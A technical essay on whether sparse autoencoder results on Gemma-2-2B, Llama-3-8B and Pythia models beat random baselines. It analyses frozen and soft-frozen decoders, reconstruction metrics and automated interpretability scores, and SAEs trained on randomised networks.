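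The bound is correct, but it concerns a demanding event, in which a latent can point exactly at the feature. The inference is about alignment in general, and a direction can align with a feature to a large degree without reaching it. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees. A decoder direction may turn through all of that angle towards any feature it likes, and in a space of 2,304 dimensions almost every feature starts out nearly perpendicular to it. If f is such a feature, the best permitted direction is

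$$d = \tau\, d^{0} + \sqrt{1-\tau^2}\, f \qquad\text{so that}\qquad d\cdot f = \sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$$

This arithmetic is not in the paper, and no published critic seems to have raised the point. Every direction in a soft-frozen decoder can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature of its own, which is almost 29 times the standard deviation of the cosine between random directions. The best match in a purely random dictionary is about 0.09, and a soft-frozen latent that starts at 0.09 can reach about 0.67.

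Several latents together can match a feature's direction better than one. If four latents each have a cosine of 0.6 with the same feature and fire together with equal strength, their components along the feature add up to 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. Their random parts point in unrelated directions, so they add up to about 0.8 × √4 = 1.6. The sum has a cosine of 0.83 with the feature. A dictionary with 32 latents per dimension has room for such groups, but the experiments do not show whether they form.

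Part of the original argument still holds. To reach the cosine of 0.8 that counts as recovery, a latent inside the cap would have to start with a cosine of at least 0.28 with the feature. The same kind of bound puts the chance of finding one such latent among 73,728 at about 10⁻³⁵. By this standard, the soft-frozen decoder almost certainly contains no recovered features, so a score that it matches cannot show recovery. But this doesn't mean that the decoder's directions are random in any useful sense.

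A partly aligned direction could be good enough for causal editing. Adding such a direction to an activation moves it by 0.6 along the intended feature. The remaining component, of length 0.8, points in a random direction, so it typically moves the activation by only about 0.8/√2,304, or 0.017, along any other particular feature. The intended effect is about 36 times as large as a typical side effect. Real features are not spread out as evenly as this calculation assumes, so the true ratio is probably lower, but a model could plausibly respond to the added direction as it would to the feature itself.

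### The ablation on τ

Korznikov and colleagues address this criticism with an ablation that varies only τ. If partial alignment explains the scores, a narrower cap should lower them. Raising τ to 0.9 reduces the largest cosine with a perpendicular feature from 0.60 to 0.44, and raising it to 0.95 reduces it to 0.31. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with both limits on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 160. The table also includes the frozen decoder with isotropic directions, which is the same control at τ = 1.

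| Decoder | Largest cosine with a feature perpendicular to the start | Explained variance | One-latent probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen, τ = 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Soft-frozen, τ = 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Soft-frozen, τ = 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen, isotropic | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

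Across the three soft-frozen rows, the reachable cosine halves, but the probing score falls by only 0.022 and the editing score by 0.047. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores used to validate SAEs are insensitive to how far the directions can move.

These differences are close to the smallest that the measurements can detect. Chanin scored one released SAE on the same layer five times with different evaluation seeds, and found that two single scores have to differ by 0.035 in one-latent probing, or 0.004 in RAVEL, to exceed the evaluation noise. The drop in probing is below that threshold. The drop in editing is well above it, but training a new SAE adds further noise. Across three seeds, the editing score at τ = 0.8 had a standard deviation of 0.038. The ablation is therefore compatible with τ having no effect on either score, and also with a moderate decline in editing.

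Going from τ = 0.95 to a completely fixed decoder (the bottom row) lowers the editing score by 0.119, more than twice the decline from τ = 0.80 to τ = 0.95. Explained variance drops by 0.261 in the same step, more than the 0.161 lost between the fully trained SAE and τ = 0.95. Both scores depend much more on whether the directions can move at all than on how far they can move. The partial-alignment account predicts this pattern. At τ = 0.95, a cosine of 0.31 is still 15 standard deviations above chance and about 16 times the typical side effect on another feature. Only the fully frozen decoder can't turn its directions towards features at all.

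The frozen decoder is also the fairest baseline for the soft-frozen one. If each isotropic direction moved to a random point at the edge of its cap, the result would be another isotropic random dictionary, no better than the first. The gain in explained variance from 0.430 to 0.785 must therefore come from movement guided by the data. Korznikov and colleagues are right that this movement can be small in angle, but it still amounts to learning directions.

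In probing, by contrast, the frozen decoder's score of 0.669 is slightly higher than any of the soft-frozen scores. Letting the decoder directions move therefore does not seem to help until the cap is removed, and perhaps only a little then. This is probably because the directions affect a probe's result only indirectly, through the gradients that trained the encoder.

### How much the free encoder contributes

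In the revised paper, Korznikov and colleagues hypothesize that an SAE can work with near-random directions because its encoder mainly performs "amortized sparse selection". The encoder would learn a quick rule for picking, from a very large random dictionary, the few directions that happen to suit each activation.

For the isotropic frozen decoder, one can estimate how well such a selection would work with almost no training. Suppose the encoder is the transpose of the random decoder, so it picks the k directions with the largest dot products with the centred activation, and its output is multiplied by one well-chosen constant. The expected explained variance is then about S/(1 + S), where S is the sum of the squared cosines between the activation and the k chosen directions. For the best 160 of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, S is about 0.69, which gives an explained variance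 of about 0.41. This estimate does not depend on how the activations are distributed, because isotropic directions are equally likely to point anywhere in the space.

BatchTopK SAEs trained with a frozen isotropic decoder and a learned encoder came close to that estimate, explaining 0.43 of the variance on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and 0.40 on layer 19. For Llama-3-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the same calculation predicts 0.30, and Korznikov and colleagues measured 0.27. A frozen isotropic decoder therefore reconstructs activations about as well as we would expect from the geometry of a large random dictionary alone. The selection hypothesis fits these results well, but it does not explain the soft-frozen decoder's 0.785, which is far higher than selecting from random directions of this kind can achieve.

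A learned encoder can greatly change what the latents respond to even if it adds little to reconstruction. On Gemma-2-2B, an SAE with a frozen decoder still trains about 170 million encoder weights on the full 500 million tokens. Its latents can become detectors for dates or legal language even though each one writes a random direction when it fires.

### Which claim each control can test

The frozen decoder tests whether a score requires learned directions. It suits explained variance and causal editing because both use the decoder, and on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B the trained SAE clearly outperforms it on both. For probing and automated interpretability, a tie with the frozen decoder shows only that a good description or probe is weak evidence about a latent's decoder direction, since a latent can have both even when that direction is random. This is a warning for anyone who reads a latent's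 description and then steers a model with its decoder direction. The tie is not evidence that random latents are interpretable, because training determined when these latents fire.

The frozen encoder is the most relevant of the three controls for that question. Its latents respond to random projections of the activation, and training sets only their thresholds and decoder vectors. If a fully trained SAE beats it on probing or interpretability, then learning when latents should fire has helped. A tie would count against the trained SAE much more than a tie with the frozen decoder would, because probing and interpretability scores both depend on when latents fire, and training would have contributed almost nothing to the frozen encoder's firing pattern. On one-latent probing at layer 12, the BatchTopK version with isotropic encoder vectors scored 0.638, below both the frozen decoder and the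 fully trained SAE.

The soft-frozen decoder tests the lazy-training hypothesis, that an SAE need not move its directions far from a random start. It can also show that a score does not guarantee close alignment with a feature. It cannot show that learned directions are unnecessary, because its directions are partly learned and may all be well aligned with something in the data. The best-known results from Korznikov and colleagues, 0.79 for explained variance and 0.73 for causal editing, both come from soft-frozen decoders. The corresponding results for full training are 0.85 and 0.72. When the directions cannot move at all, the best BatchTopK results on the same layer are 0.57 and 0.56.

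## Reconstruction

An SAE whose decoder directions stay at isotropic random values explains 0.43 of the variance on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. It can explain this much because its dictionary has 73,728 directions, enough that some of them fit any given activation fairly well.

### Why random directions reconstruct anything

Even with the best coefficients, a weighted sum of 160 random directions chosen independently of an activation can reproduce only the part of the activation that lies in the subspace they span. If the activation is equally likely to point anywhere in 2,304 dimensions, that part holds on average 160/2,304, or about 7%, of its squared length.

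Now suppose a greedy procedure can look at the activation and pick from all 73,728 directions. It takes the direction that best matches the activation, subtracts that direction's contribution, looks for the best match to the remainder, and repeats. If the chosen direction has cosine c with the remainder, the subtraction multiplies the remainder's squared length by 1 − c². The best-match formula gives c ≈ 0.088 for a random dictionary of this size, so each pick removes about 0.77% of what is left, compared with 0.04% for a blind pick. After k = 160 picks, the captured share is

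$$1-(1-c^2)^{k} = 1-(1-0.0077)^{160} \approx 0.71$$

This is an idealised estimate, but it shows that choice alone can raise the captured share from 7% to roughly 70% without any learning.

*Lossy Compression via Sparse Linear Regression* (Venkataramanan, Sarkar and Tatikonda, 2012) derives the same kind of decay for compressing data with a random matrix. Its encoder takes each pick from a separate block of columns, so the remainder is always independent of the columns it is compared with. The 70% estimate assumes the same independence, as if every pick had 73,728 fresh directions to choose from. An SAE has only one dictionary, so later picks match less well once the best matches are gone. Splitting the 73,728 directions into 160 blocks of about 461 and taking the best from each would capture a little under half. Counting the possible sets of 160 directions gives an upper limit of about 73%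 for any selection method. A full greedy search of one dictionary would probably capture an amount between these two figures.

An SAE's encoder computes every pre-activation in one pass and keeps the largest, without searching, so it can't take into account what the other chosen directions already cover. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes this as amortised inference, which gives up some precision for speed. With a random dictionary, the loss of accuracy is large, and one-pass selection lowers the estimate to the 0.41 derived earlier. Learned dictionaries lose some accuracy too. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, kept trained decoders fixed and replaced their encoders with orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy search that refits all the coefficients after each pick. Of the several replacement algorithms tried,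 this one improved reconstruction the most.

The one-pass estimate for an isotropic dictionary is the same even though real activations are not isotropic. The shape of the data matters when the dictionary or the encoder reflects it. Covariance-matched directions point more often to where activations vary, so the best matches are closer. A trained dictionary can improve the matches further by storing directions that recur in the data. BatchTopK may also improve reconstruction slightly, because it tends to give more than 160 latents to activations with large norms, which account for much of the variance.

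### Trained and frozen SAEs compared

The table shows the explained variance that Korznikov and colleagues report for BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds. The unexplained share is in brackets.

| Version | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | Llama-3-8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 (0.148) | 0.887 (0.113) | 0.805 (0.195) |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 (0.215) | 0.812 (0.188) | 0.699 (0.301) |
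| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched | 0.570 (0.430) | 0.555 (0.445) | 0.426 (0.574) |
| Frozen decoder, isotropic | 0.430 (0.570) | 0.404 (0.596) | 0.268 (0.732) |
| Frozen encoder, isotropic | 0.475 (0.525) | 0.562 (0.438) | 0.424 (0.576) |

In their revised conclusion, Korznikov and colleagues list reconstruction among the scores on which frozen baselines "match" fully trained SAEs. The soft-frozen decoder comes closest, with 92% of the trained SAE's explained variance on layer 12. But the bracketed figures show that it leaves between 45% and 66% more variance unexplained than full training does, and the best fully frozen control in each column leaves about three to four times as much. These gaps are much larger than the variation across seeds, which has a standard deviation of at most 0.004 for every entry in the table.

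The absolute difference and the ratio of unexplained variance are both valid ways to state the gap. But the ratio grows quickly as the trained SAE's explained variance approaches 1, so a paper that quotes only the ratio can make a small absolute difference look dramatic. Another useful measure is the number of latents a random dictionary would need to match the trained SAE. On layer 12, the trained SAE explains 0.852 of the variance with 160 active latents per token. The geometry above implies that an isotropic dictionary would need about 1,100 if the encoder picks directions in one pass and then gives them the best possible coefficients.

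Korznikov and colleagues also point out that soft-frozen BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs reconstruct about as well as fully trained ReLU SAEs, the older design. Nearly fixed directions can therefore compete with a fully trained SAE. But restricting the directions worsens reconstruction about as much as going back to the older design does, and researchers do not usually treat that difference as negligible.

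Freezing either the encoder or the decoder removes most of the gain from training. On layer 12, an untrained isotropic dictionary scores an estimated 0.41. Training only the encoder raises this to 0.43, training only the decoder raises it to 0.475, and training both raises it to 0.852. This seems to be because a latent helps only if it fires when its direction is present and that direction is useful for reconstruction.

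The JumpReLU results are similar to those for BatchTopK, except with a frozen isotropic encoder on layer 12, where the JumpReLU SAE explains 0.609 of the variance and the BatchTopK SAE explains 0.475. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, which probably makes up for some of the unevenness in how random encoder vectors fire. The advantage is much smaller on layer 19 (0.590 against 0.562) and on Llama-3-8B (0.473 against 0.424).

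Dimension also affects the gap. From Gemma-2-2B at layer 12 to Llama-3-8B, explained variance falls by 0.047 for the fully trained SAE and by 0.162 for the isotropic frozen decoder. The number of active latents stays at 160, but they have to cover 4,096 dimensions instead of 2,304. A wider gap on a larger model therefore doesn't by itself show that its SAE learned more. Gaps should be compared across models at a similar ratio of L0 to dimension, or at least reported with what the geometry predicts for each model.

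*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) reports the same ordering in an independent test outside language models. The SAEs were trained on two sets of vectors that summarise satellite imagery, AlphaEarth (64 dimensions) and Tessera (128 dimensions), with one vector for each 10-metre pixel. Each SAE had 1,024 latents, with 16 active on average, and the control was a BatchTopK SAE with a frozen isotropic decoder. On AlphaEarth, the trained SAE left 2.7% of the variance unexplained and the control left 22%. On Tessera, the figures were 8.4% and 47%. Changing the training seed, or varying the number of latents from 512 to 2,048, changed explained variance by less than 0.01.

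Benson and colleagues also compared the random dictionary with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance in the data. On AlphaEarth, the random dictionary explained 0.78 of the variance and the first 16 principal components explained 0.70. On Tessera, the figures were nearly equal, at 0.54 and 0.52. PCA uses the same 16 directions for every pixel, whereas the SAE can choose a different 16 from 1,024 each time. Beating PCA at equal L0 is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned good directions, since a random dictionary can do it too.

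The control also scored higher here than expected from one-pass selection among random directions, which would give about 0.61 on AlphaEarth and 0.44 on Tessera. Only the encoder learned from the data, so most of the difference must come from it. A learned encoder added far less on Gemma-2-2B, so its benefit with a random dictionary seems to depend on the data.

### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

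Explained variance counts all errors equally, whether or not the language model is sensitive to them. Two other measures are based on the model's output when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. Cross-entropy loss measures how well the model then predicts the next token. KL divergence measures how far its predicted probabilities move from those it gives with the original activation.

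Korznikov and colleagues report both in their appendix. In the first version of the paper, they describe the results for the frozen decoder and frozen encoder as "modest degradation" compared with full training, and they write that the soft-frozen decoder closely matches fully trained ReLU SAEs and sometimes does better. They make a stronger claim in the revised version's cross-entropy caption, that the frozen baselines match fully trained SAEs. Isolating the effect of training requires comparing trained and soft-frozen SAEs of the same design. When a soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE matches a trained ReLU SAE, the difference in design could offset a loss from freezing.

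How a paper scales cross-entropy can also hide a gap between two reconstructions. Loss recovered gives a score of 0 to the loss from zeroing a whole layer's activation, which can be far higher than the normal loss. Suppose a model's normal loss is 2.5 and zeroing raises it to 12.5. A reconstruction that gives a loss of 2.6 then scores 0.99, and one that gives 3.0 scores 0.95. The scores look almost equal, but the second reconstruction adds five times as much loss as the first. Reporting the added loss directly avoids this problem, just as unexplained variance is easier to compare than explained variance when the scores are high.

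### When the control itself fails

Korznikov and colleagues compared a fully trained SAE with a frozen version 30 times, and the trained SAE explained more variance every time, by a statistically significant margin. One of these comparisons should not count, because its control, the JumpReLU SAE with a covariance-matched frozen decoder, collapsed on Llama-3-8B in all three seeds.

The JumpReLU SAE with covariance-matched directions had an explained variance of 0.000 and a probing accuracy of 0.500, which is what one would expect if no latent ever fired and the SAE returned the same vector for every input. JumpReLU's penalty on active latents makes such a collapse possible. If a fixed direction reduces the error by less than the penalty for using it, training can lower the loss by raising the latent's threshold, and this can continue until no latent fires. BatchTopK always keeps a set number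 of latents, so it can't collapse in this way, and with the same kind of decoder on the same model it explained 0.426 of the variance. The JumpReLU version with isotropic directions also trained normally and explained 0.291. The failure therefore seems to come from how this one configuration trained, and it doesn't measure how well covariance-matched directions can reconstruct.

Including a failed run can distort a summary. The four frozen-decoder configurations on Llama-3-8B average 0.246, but the three that didn't fail average 0.328. Korznikov and colleagues avoid this problem in their main comparison by using the best frozen version of each design.

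Partial failures are harder to judge. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the JumpReLU SAE with a covariance-matched frozen encoder had an explained variance of −0.017, with a standard deviation of 0.076 across seeds, about 20 times the typical spread. This looks like unstable training. The BatchTopK equivalent had an explained variance of only 0.112, but its results differed by no more than 0.004 across seeds, so it may be a control that works as designed but reconstructs poorly.

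One check that takes little compute is to score the same random dictionary without any training, using the transpose of its decoder as the encoder and one constant to scale the output. Training half of an SAE should not make the score much worse than this. If it does, the run needs a lower penalty or different starting thresholds before anyone compares it with a trained SAE. A collapse will usually show up sooner in L0 and the share of dead latents at the end of training.

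### What a win on reconstruction supports

A fully trained SAE should reconstruct activations better than any of the frozen controls, because it minimises reconstruction error directly and has more free parameters to do so. A large lead on held-out data is more informative than a lead alone, because it means that the activations have regularities that the trained dictionary fits and a random one does not. This supports the claim that training fitted the SAE to the distribution of the activations. It does not show that the language model's own training produced those regularities, since an SAE can also fit the activations of a network with random weights.

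Reconstruction error is also less noisy than most SAE metrics. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design that differed in a single setting, with three seeds each, and tested which of 34 metrics distinguished the variants. Only seven did so clearly better than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. A difference in reconstruction between two SAEs is therefore likely to be real, even when it is too small to matter for interpretation.

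Good reconstruction is much weaker evidence about single directions, because the error depends only on the sum of the active latents. For example, two perpendicular features of equal strength might occur together 90% of the time and separately 5% of the time each. A single latent that points halfway between them captures about 97% of their combined squared length, and uses one active latent instead of two when both occur. Training for sparsity can favour this latent, although it represents neither feature. On synthetic data with known features, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs that explained 71% of the variance but recovered fewer than a tenth of the true directions.

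PCA components can also explain most of the variance in real data without each matching a single concept. The first 16 components explain most of the variance in AlphaEarth, but when Benson and colleagues compared individual components with maps of land cover and other known properties, the typical component was associated with 9 of 20 concept groups.

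## Automated interpretability scores

Automated interpretability produces a description and a score for each latent, so it is better than reconstruction error for judging whether a single latent has a meaning. Reconstruction error reveals little about single latents because it describes the whole dictionary at once.

### The scoring procedure

The common versions all follow the same steps:

1. Run the language model over a large body of text and record the latent's activation on every token.
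2. Collect the excerpts with the highest activations and mark the tokens on which the latent fires.
3. Give these excerpts to a language model, the explainer, which writes a short description.
4. Assemble test excerpts that the explainer has not read, some on which the latent fires strongly and some on which it fires weakly or not at all.
5. Give the description and the test excerpts to another language model, the judge, which predicts the latent's activity.
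6. Compare the predictions with the recorded activations.

The versions differ mainly in what the judge has to predict:

| Version | The judge's task | Usual score | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation on every token | Correlation | 0 |
| Detection | Decide whether an excerpt activates the latent | Accuracy or area under the ROC curve | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens are the activating ones | Area under the ROC curve | 0.5 |

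A score reflects the explainer and the judge as well as the latent. Two latents from Pythia-6.9B, the largest model that Heap and colleagues studied, illustrate this. One, in layer 28, fires inside the name "Procter", and all five of its displayed excerpts are about Procter & Gamble. The explainer described it as short fragments of words, and it scored 0.713. The other, in layer 0, fires on "Kre" in names such as Kreikas and Kreiger. The explainer wrongly described it as words starting with "Re" that often indicate repetition or return, yet it scored 0.961. This is probably because the judge only had to tell marks on "Kre" from marks on unrelated tokens, and the description was close enough for that.

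### How the test texts change the score

In simulation scoring, a mixture of strongly activating and random excerpts can produce a high correlation even if the description explains very little. Suppose a latent's activation averages 7 on the tokens of its top excerpts, with a standard deviation of 3, and 1 on the tokens of random excerpts, with a standard deviation of 1. The test contains equal numbers of each. If the description only helps the judge to recognise the top excerpts, it can predict 7 for every token in them and 1 for every other token. The variance between the two groups is 9 and the average variance within them is 5, so the correlation is

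$$\sqrt{\frac{9}{9+5}} \approx 0.80$$

The judge would reach 0.80 without predicting any variation within an excerpt. The same description would score zero if it were tested only on random excerpts.

In detection scoring with equal numbers of activating and non-activating excerpts, the accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{recall} + 1 - \text{false-positive rate}\right)$$

Recall is the share of activating excerpts that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-activating excerpts that it accepts. The false-positive rate depends heavily on which non-activating excerpts the experimenter chooses. Random excerpts rarely resemble the description, so even a vague description produces few false positives.

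Testing on equal numbers of activating and non-activating excerpts also makes mistakes look less serious than they would be in ordinary text. A recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 give an accuracy of 0.90, the average for fully trained SAEs in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments. If the latent fires on 1% of ordinary excerpts and the error rates stay the same, only about 8% of the judge's predictions that it fires would be correct. The description would still be informative, but it would not adequately specify when the latent fires.

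### The first comparison with random directions

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, an early SAE paper, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) compared SAE latents with random directions. They mostly used Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 dimensions, and SAEs with twice as many latents as dimensions. Each latent used the same vector for its encoder and decoder, so a random direction corresponds to a latent whose encoder and decoder are both random.

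They scored the latents by simulation, following a protocol OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons. They took one 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText and recorded each latent's activations, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They gave GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations, and it wrote a description of the latent. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's activations on five other top fragments and five random ones, 640 tokens in all.

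The comparison covered 150 latents or directions per method. It compared the SAE with random directions, the individual coordinates of the activation vector (neurons), PCA, and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the activations are as far as possible from a normal distribution. SAE latents scored clearly higher on average in the early layers. Their advantage shrank with depth, and they scored about the same as ICA in layer 4 and had almost no advantage in the last of the six layers. Neurons in the residual stream did no better than random directions.

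The SAE latents varied widely in interpretability. The first five in the layer-1 dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, averaging 0.31. These scores are correlations, so they are not comparable with accuracies of 0.90 in later work.

To address the possible objection that mixing top and random fragments inflates the score, Cunningham and colleagues also scored random fragments alone. All methods did much worse, but the SAE latents still consistently beat the alternatives, especially in the early layers. They argue that random-only scoring probably understates the SAE's advantage, because a small random sample rarely contains a strong activation of a sparse latent.

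The comparison may also be unfair because an SAE latent has a bias, in practice always negative, so it fires only when the activation lies far enough along its direction. A random direction or principal component with its negative values set to zero is active on half of the space. To check whether this explained the result, Cunningham and colleagues let only a fixed number of PCA or ICA directions be active on each token, equal to the average for an SAE. This removed at most a small fraction of the SAE's lead. The check did not include random directions, so it doesn't show how well a random direction with a matched threshold would have scored.

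A direction's score was also weakly correlated, at about 0.2, with the skew of its activations. A plausible explanation is that a direction that isolates one rare feature should have skewed activations, near zero most of the time and occasionally very high. A direction that mixes many unrelated features, as most random directions do, should have roughly normally distributed activations, by the central limit theorem.

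### SAEs trained on randomised networks

Cunningham and colleagues showed that learned directions get better descriptions than random ones in most layers of a small trained network. They did not test whether the same is true in an untrained network.

Heap and colleagues released their test of this in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They later gave it the title under which it appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and which puts the emphasis on the metrics instead of the autoencoders. They trained SAEs on five sizes of Pythia model, with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and compared the original networks with four alternatives:

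- **Step-0.** The published weights of the same model before any training.
- **Re-randomised, including embeddings.** Fresh Gaussian values for every weight matrix, with the mean and variance of the trained matrix. The embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the input, are random too.
- **Re-randomised, excluding embeddings.** The same, except that the trained input embeddings and the matching output matrix stay in place.
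- **Noise-input control.** The trained network, but with new Gaussian noise in place of the embedding every time a token occurs, so that the same word never has a consistent vector.

Each TopK SAE had 64 latents per dimension, with 32 active per token, and was trained on 100 million tokens. Heap and colleagues scored 100 random latents from each SAE, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write the explanations and judge them. The work took about one hour per alternative on Pythia-70M and 70 hours on Pythia-6.9B, on one A100 GPU, so anyone who can train the original SAE has enough compute to run the control.

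#### Scores

On Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing curves for the trained network and all three random-weight versions overlapped, while the noise-input control stayed near chance. Five latents from that control scored between 0.464 and 0.565. This shows that the explainer and judge don't produce high scores for latents that have no stable relationship to the text.

The scores overlapped less in small models. On Pythia-70M, the randomised networks scored relatively low, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. This is consistent with an earlier result, mentioned by Heap and colleagues, in which automated interpretability clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. They suggest that latents become more specific, and so easier to describe, in larger dictionaries. The vocabulary may also matter. Pythia has about 50,000 distinct tokens, while the SAE on Pythia-70M has 32,768 latents and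 the one on Pythia-6.9B has 262,144, so only the larger dictionary has room for a separate latent for every token. Dictionary size can't be the whole explanation, because varying it on Pythia-160M from 16 to 128 latents per dimension did not change how the networks ranked.

The comparison came out much the same in several other checks, including training some of the SAEs on a billion tokens and repeating the Pythia-70M experiments with five seeds. On Pythia-1B, an SAE with only two latents per dimension and four active per token reconstructed much worse than the default SAE but had similar interpretability scores, so similar scores don't imply similar reconstruction. Severe undertraining did lower the scores. After only one million tokens of training, SAEs on the same model scored slightly lower in the earliest layers and much lower in later layers.

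#### Reconstruction

In many settings, the SAEs also reconstructed the activations of randomised networks about as well as those of trained ones, as measured by explained variance and by the cosine similarity between each activation and its reconstruction. The noise-input control often scored far worse on both measures.

The two re-randomised networks resembled the trained network more closely than the step-0 network did. Heap and colleagues attribute this to the size of the weights, which training changes and re-randomisation preserves. A control that uses initial weights may therefore differ from the trained network partly because of weight size, so it makes sense to run a re-randomised control too. Loss recovered is useless here, because a random network predicts text very badly whether or not an SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations.

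#### Where the structure comes from

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. Text has sparse structure, since most words and topics are absent from any one passage, and a random network may preserve that structure. Alternatively, a random network may make its inputs sparser, or create sparsity in inputs that had none.

They tested whether both explanations are plausible using artificial data in which 512 features share 256 dimensions and about five are active at a time. They passed the data through a small random network, trained SAEs on its inputs and outputs, and repeated the process with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and variance. On the inputs, SAEs needed much less activity to explain a given share of the variance in the data with features than in the noise. On the outputs, this difference was much smaller, which suggests that a random network gives its outputs some sparsity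 regardless of the input. Word vectors from GloVe, a standard set trained on text, also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random network, though this test used only one seed.

The paper does not establish the mechanism. But sparsity that a random network creates from noise could improve reconstruction without improving descriptions, since nothing would connect the resulting latents to words. A high interpretability score requires activations that carry information about the text, and consistent token embeddings are enough to provide it. Even random embeddings give every occurrence of "papers" the same starting vector, and later layers of a random network add to that vector without necessarily obscuring it.

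The randomised-network result may also be specific to language. Heap and colleagues point to earlier work on chess-playing transformers, where SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork is not a token in the input and need not be rare, so an SAE can't find it just by recognising tokens.

#### Abstractness

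The example latents from randomised networks look very much like token detectors. Heap and colleagues show nine from Pythia-6.9B, and in the excerpts each fires on a single token: "trainers", "papers", "Fest", "lat", "small", "tasks", "Pul", "Stark" and "Christian". The latents fire consistently, but without regard to meaning. The "Stark" latent, from layer 20, fires on Starkville, the company Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The "lat" latent fires on parts of "latimes", "superlative" and the surname Dovlatov.

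To measure this, Heap and colleagues compute how widely a latent's activation spreads over different tokens. If p_t is the share of the latent's total activation, over its top excerpts, that falls on token t, the token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

The entropy of a latent's activation across tokens is 0 if the latent fires on only one token, and it rises as the activation spreads over more. The average entropy increases with depth in trained networks. It tends to be lower in randomised networks and does not increase with depth in the same way.

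Heap and colleagues also give the scores of two randomly chosen latents from each of eight layers of the trained Pythia-6.9B:

| Layer | Fuzzing scores | Token entropies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.961, 0.970 | 0.009, 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.993, 0.841 | 0.096, 0.233 |
| 8 | 0.797, 0.962 | 0.097, 0.057 |
| 12 | 0.839, 0.967 | 0.443, 0.164 |
| 16 | 0.957, 0.867 | 0.414, 0.544 |
| 20 | 0.900, 0.769 | 0.639, 0.434 |
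| 24 | 0.698, 0.795 | 0.738, 0.448 |
| 28 | 0.713, 0.625 | 0.423, 0.484 |

Two latents per layer are too few to estimate a layer's average, but the pattern across all sixteen latents is fairly clear. The average entropy rises from 0.14 in the first four layers in the table to 0.52 in the last four, while the average score falls from 0.92 to 0.79. The layer-4 latent that scored 0.993 fires on the word "black". A layer-20 latent fires on parts of surnames such as Dunham, Jolie and Colman, and scored 0.900 despite an entropy of 0.639.

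Latents like the surname one distinguish the trained network from the randomised ones. In randomised networks, the score falls as entropy rises, so latents that fire on many different tokens tend to have poor descriptions. In the trained network the relationship is weaker, and some latents combine high entropy with a high score. Averaging over all latents hides this difference. It can even favour the randomised networks, because the trained network's more abstract latents are harder to describe than a detector for "papers". A fairer comparison would group latents by entropy and compare scores within each group.

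Heap and colleagues acknowledge that entropy alone does not measure abstractness. Latents from the noise-input control have high entropies, between 0.556 and 0.609 in the five examples, because they fire on unrelated words. Only high entropy together with a high score suggests that a latent responds to something shared by many different tokens.

### Frozen encoders and frozen decoders

Korznikov and colleagues scored their partly random SAEs on 200 live latents chosen at random from each version, at an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. GPT-4o-mini read up to 15 top excerpts for each latent and wrote a description. A separate instance then used the description to judge which of 100 test texts activated the latent. Half of them did, at varying strengths.

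Korznikov and colleagues report an average automated interpretability score of 0.90 for fully trained BatchTopK SAEs. For the soft-frozen decoder, they report 0.88 in the main text and 0.87 in the abstract. They conclude that interpretable latents don't require learned directions.

This near-tie is expected because the judge's only task is to predict when a latent fires, and the soft-frozen SAE has a fully trained encoder. Its score shows that a learned encoder produces describable firing patterns even when its decoder can't move far from its initialization.

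With a frozen encoder, where random vectors drive the firing, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues call this "a modest fraction of highly interpretable latents" and present it as further evidence that random components can be interpretable. But it also implies a large gap in the average. If 70% of latents score at most 0.7 and the other 30% at most 1, the average can't exceed

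$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.79$$

and it is probably much lower, since few latents will sit exactly at these limits. The fully trained SAE is therefore at least 0.11 ahead of the frozen encoder, compared with 0.02 or 0.03 ahead of the soft-frozen decoder.

By the same reasoning, at least two-thirds of the trained SAE's sampled latents must score above 0.7, because their average is 0.90. Latents with a trained encoder are therefore 2.2 to 3.3 times as likely to score above 0.7 as latents with a random encoder. The difference between the dictionaries is clear, but a high score is weak evidence about any single latent. If the sample is representative, a frozen-encoder SAE with 73,728 latents contains about 22,000 that score above 0.7.

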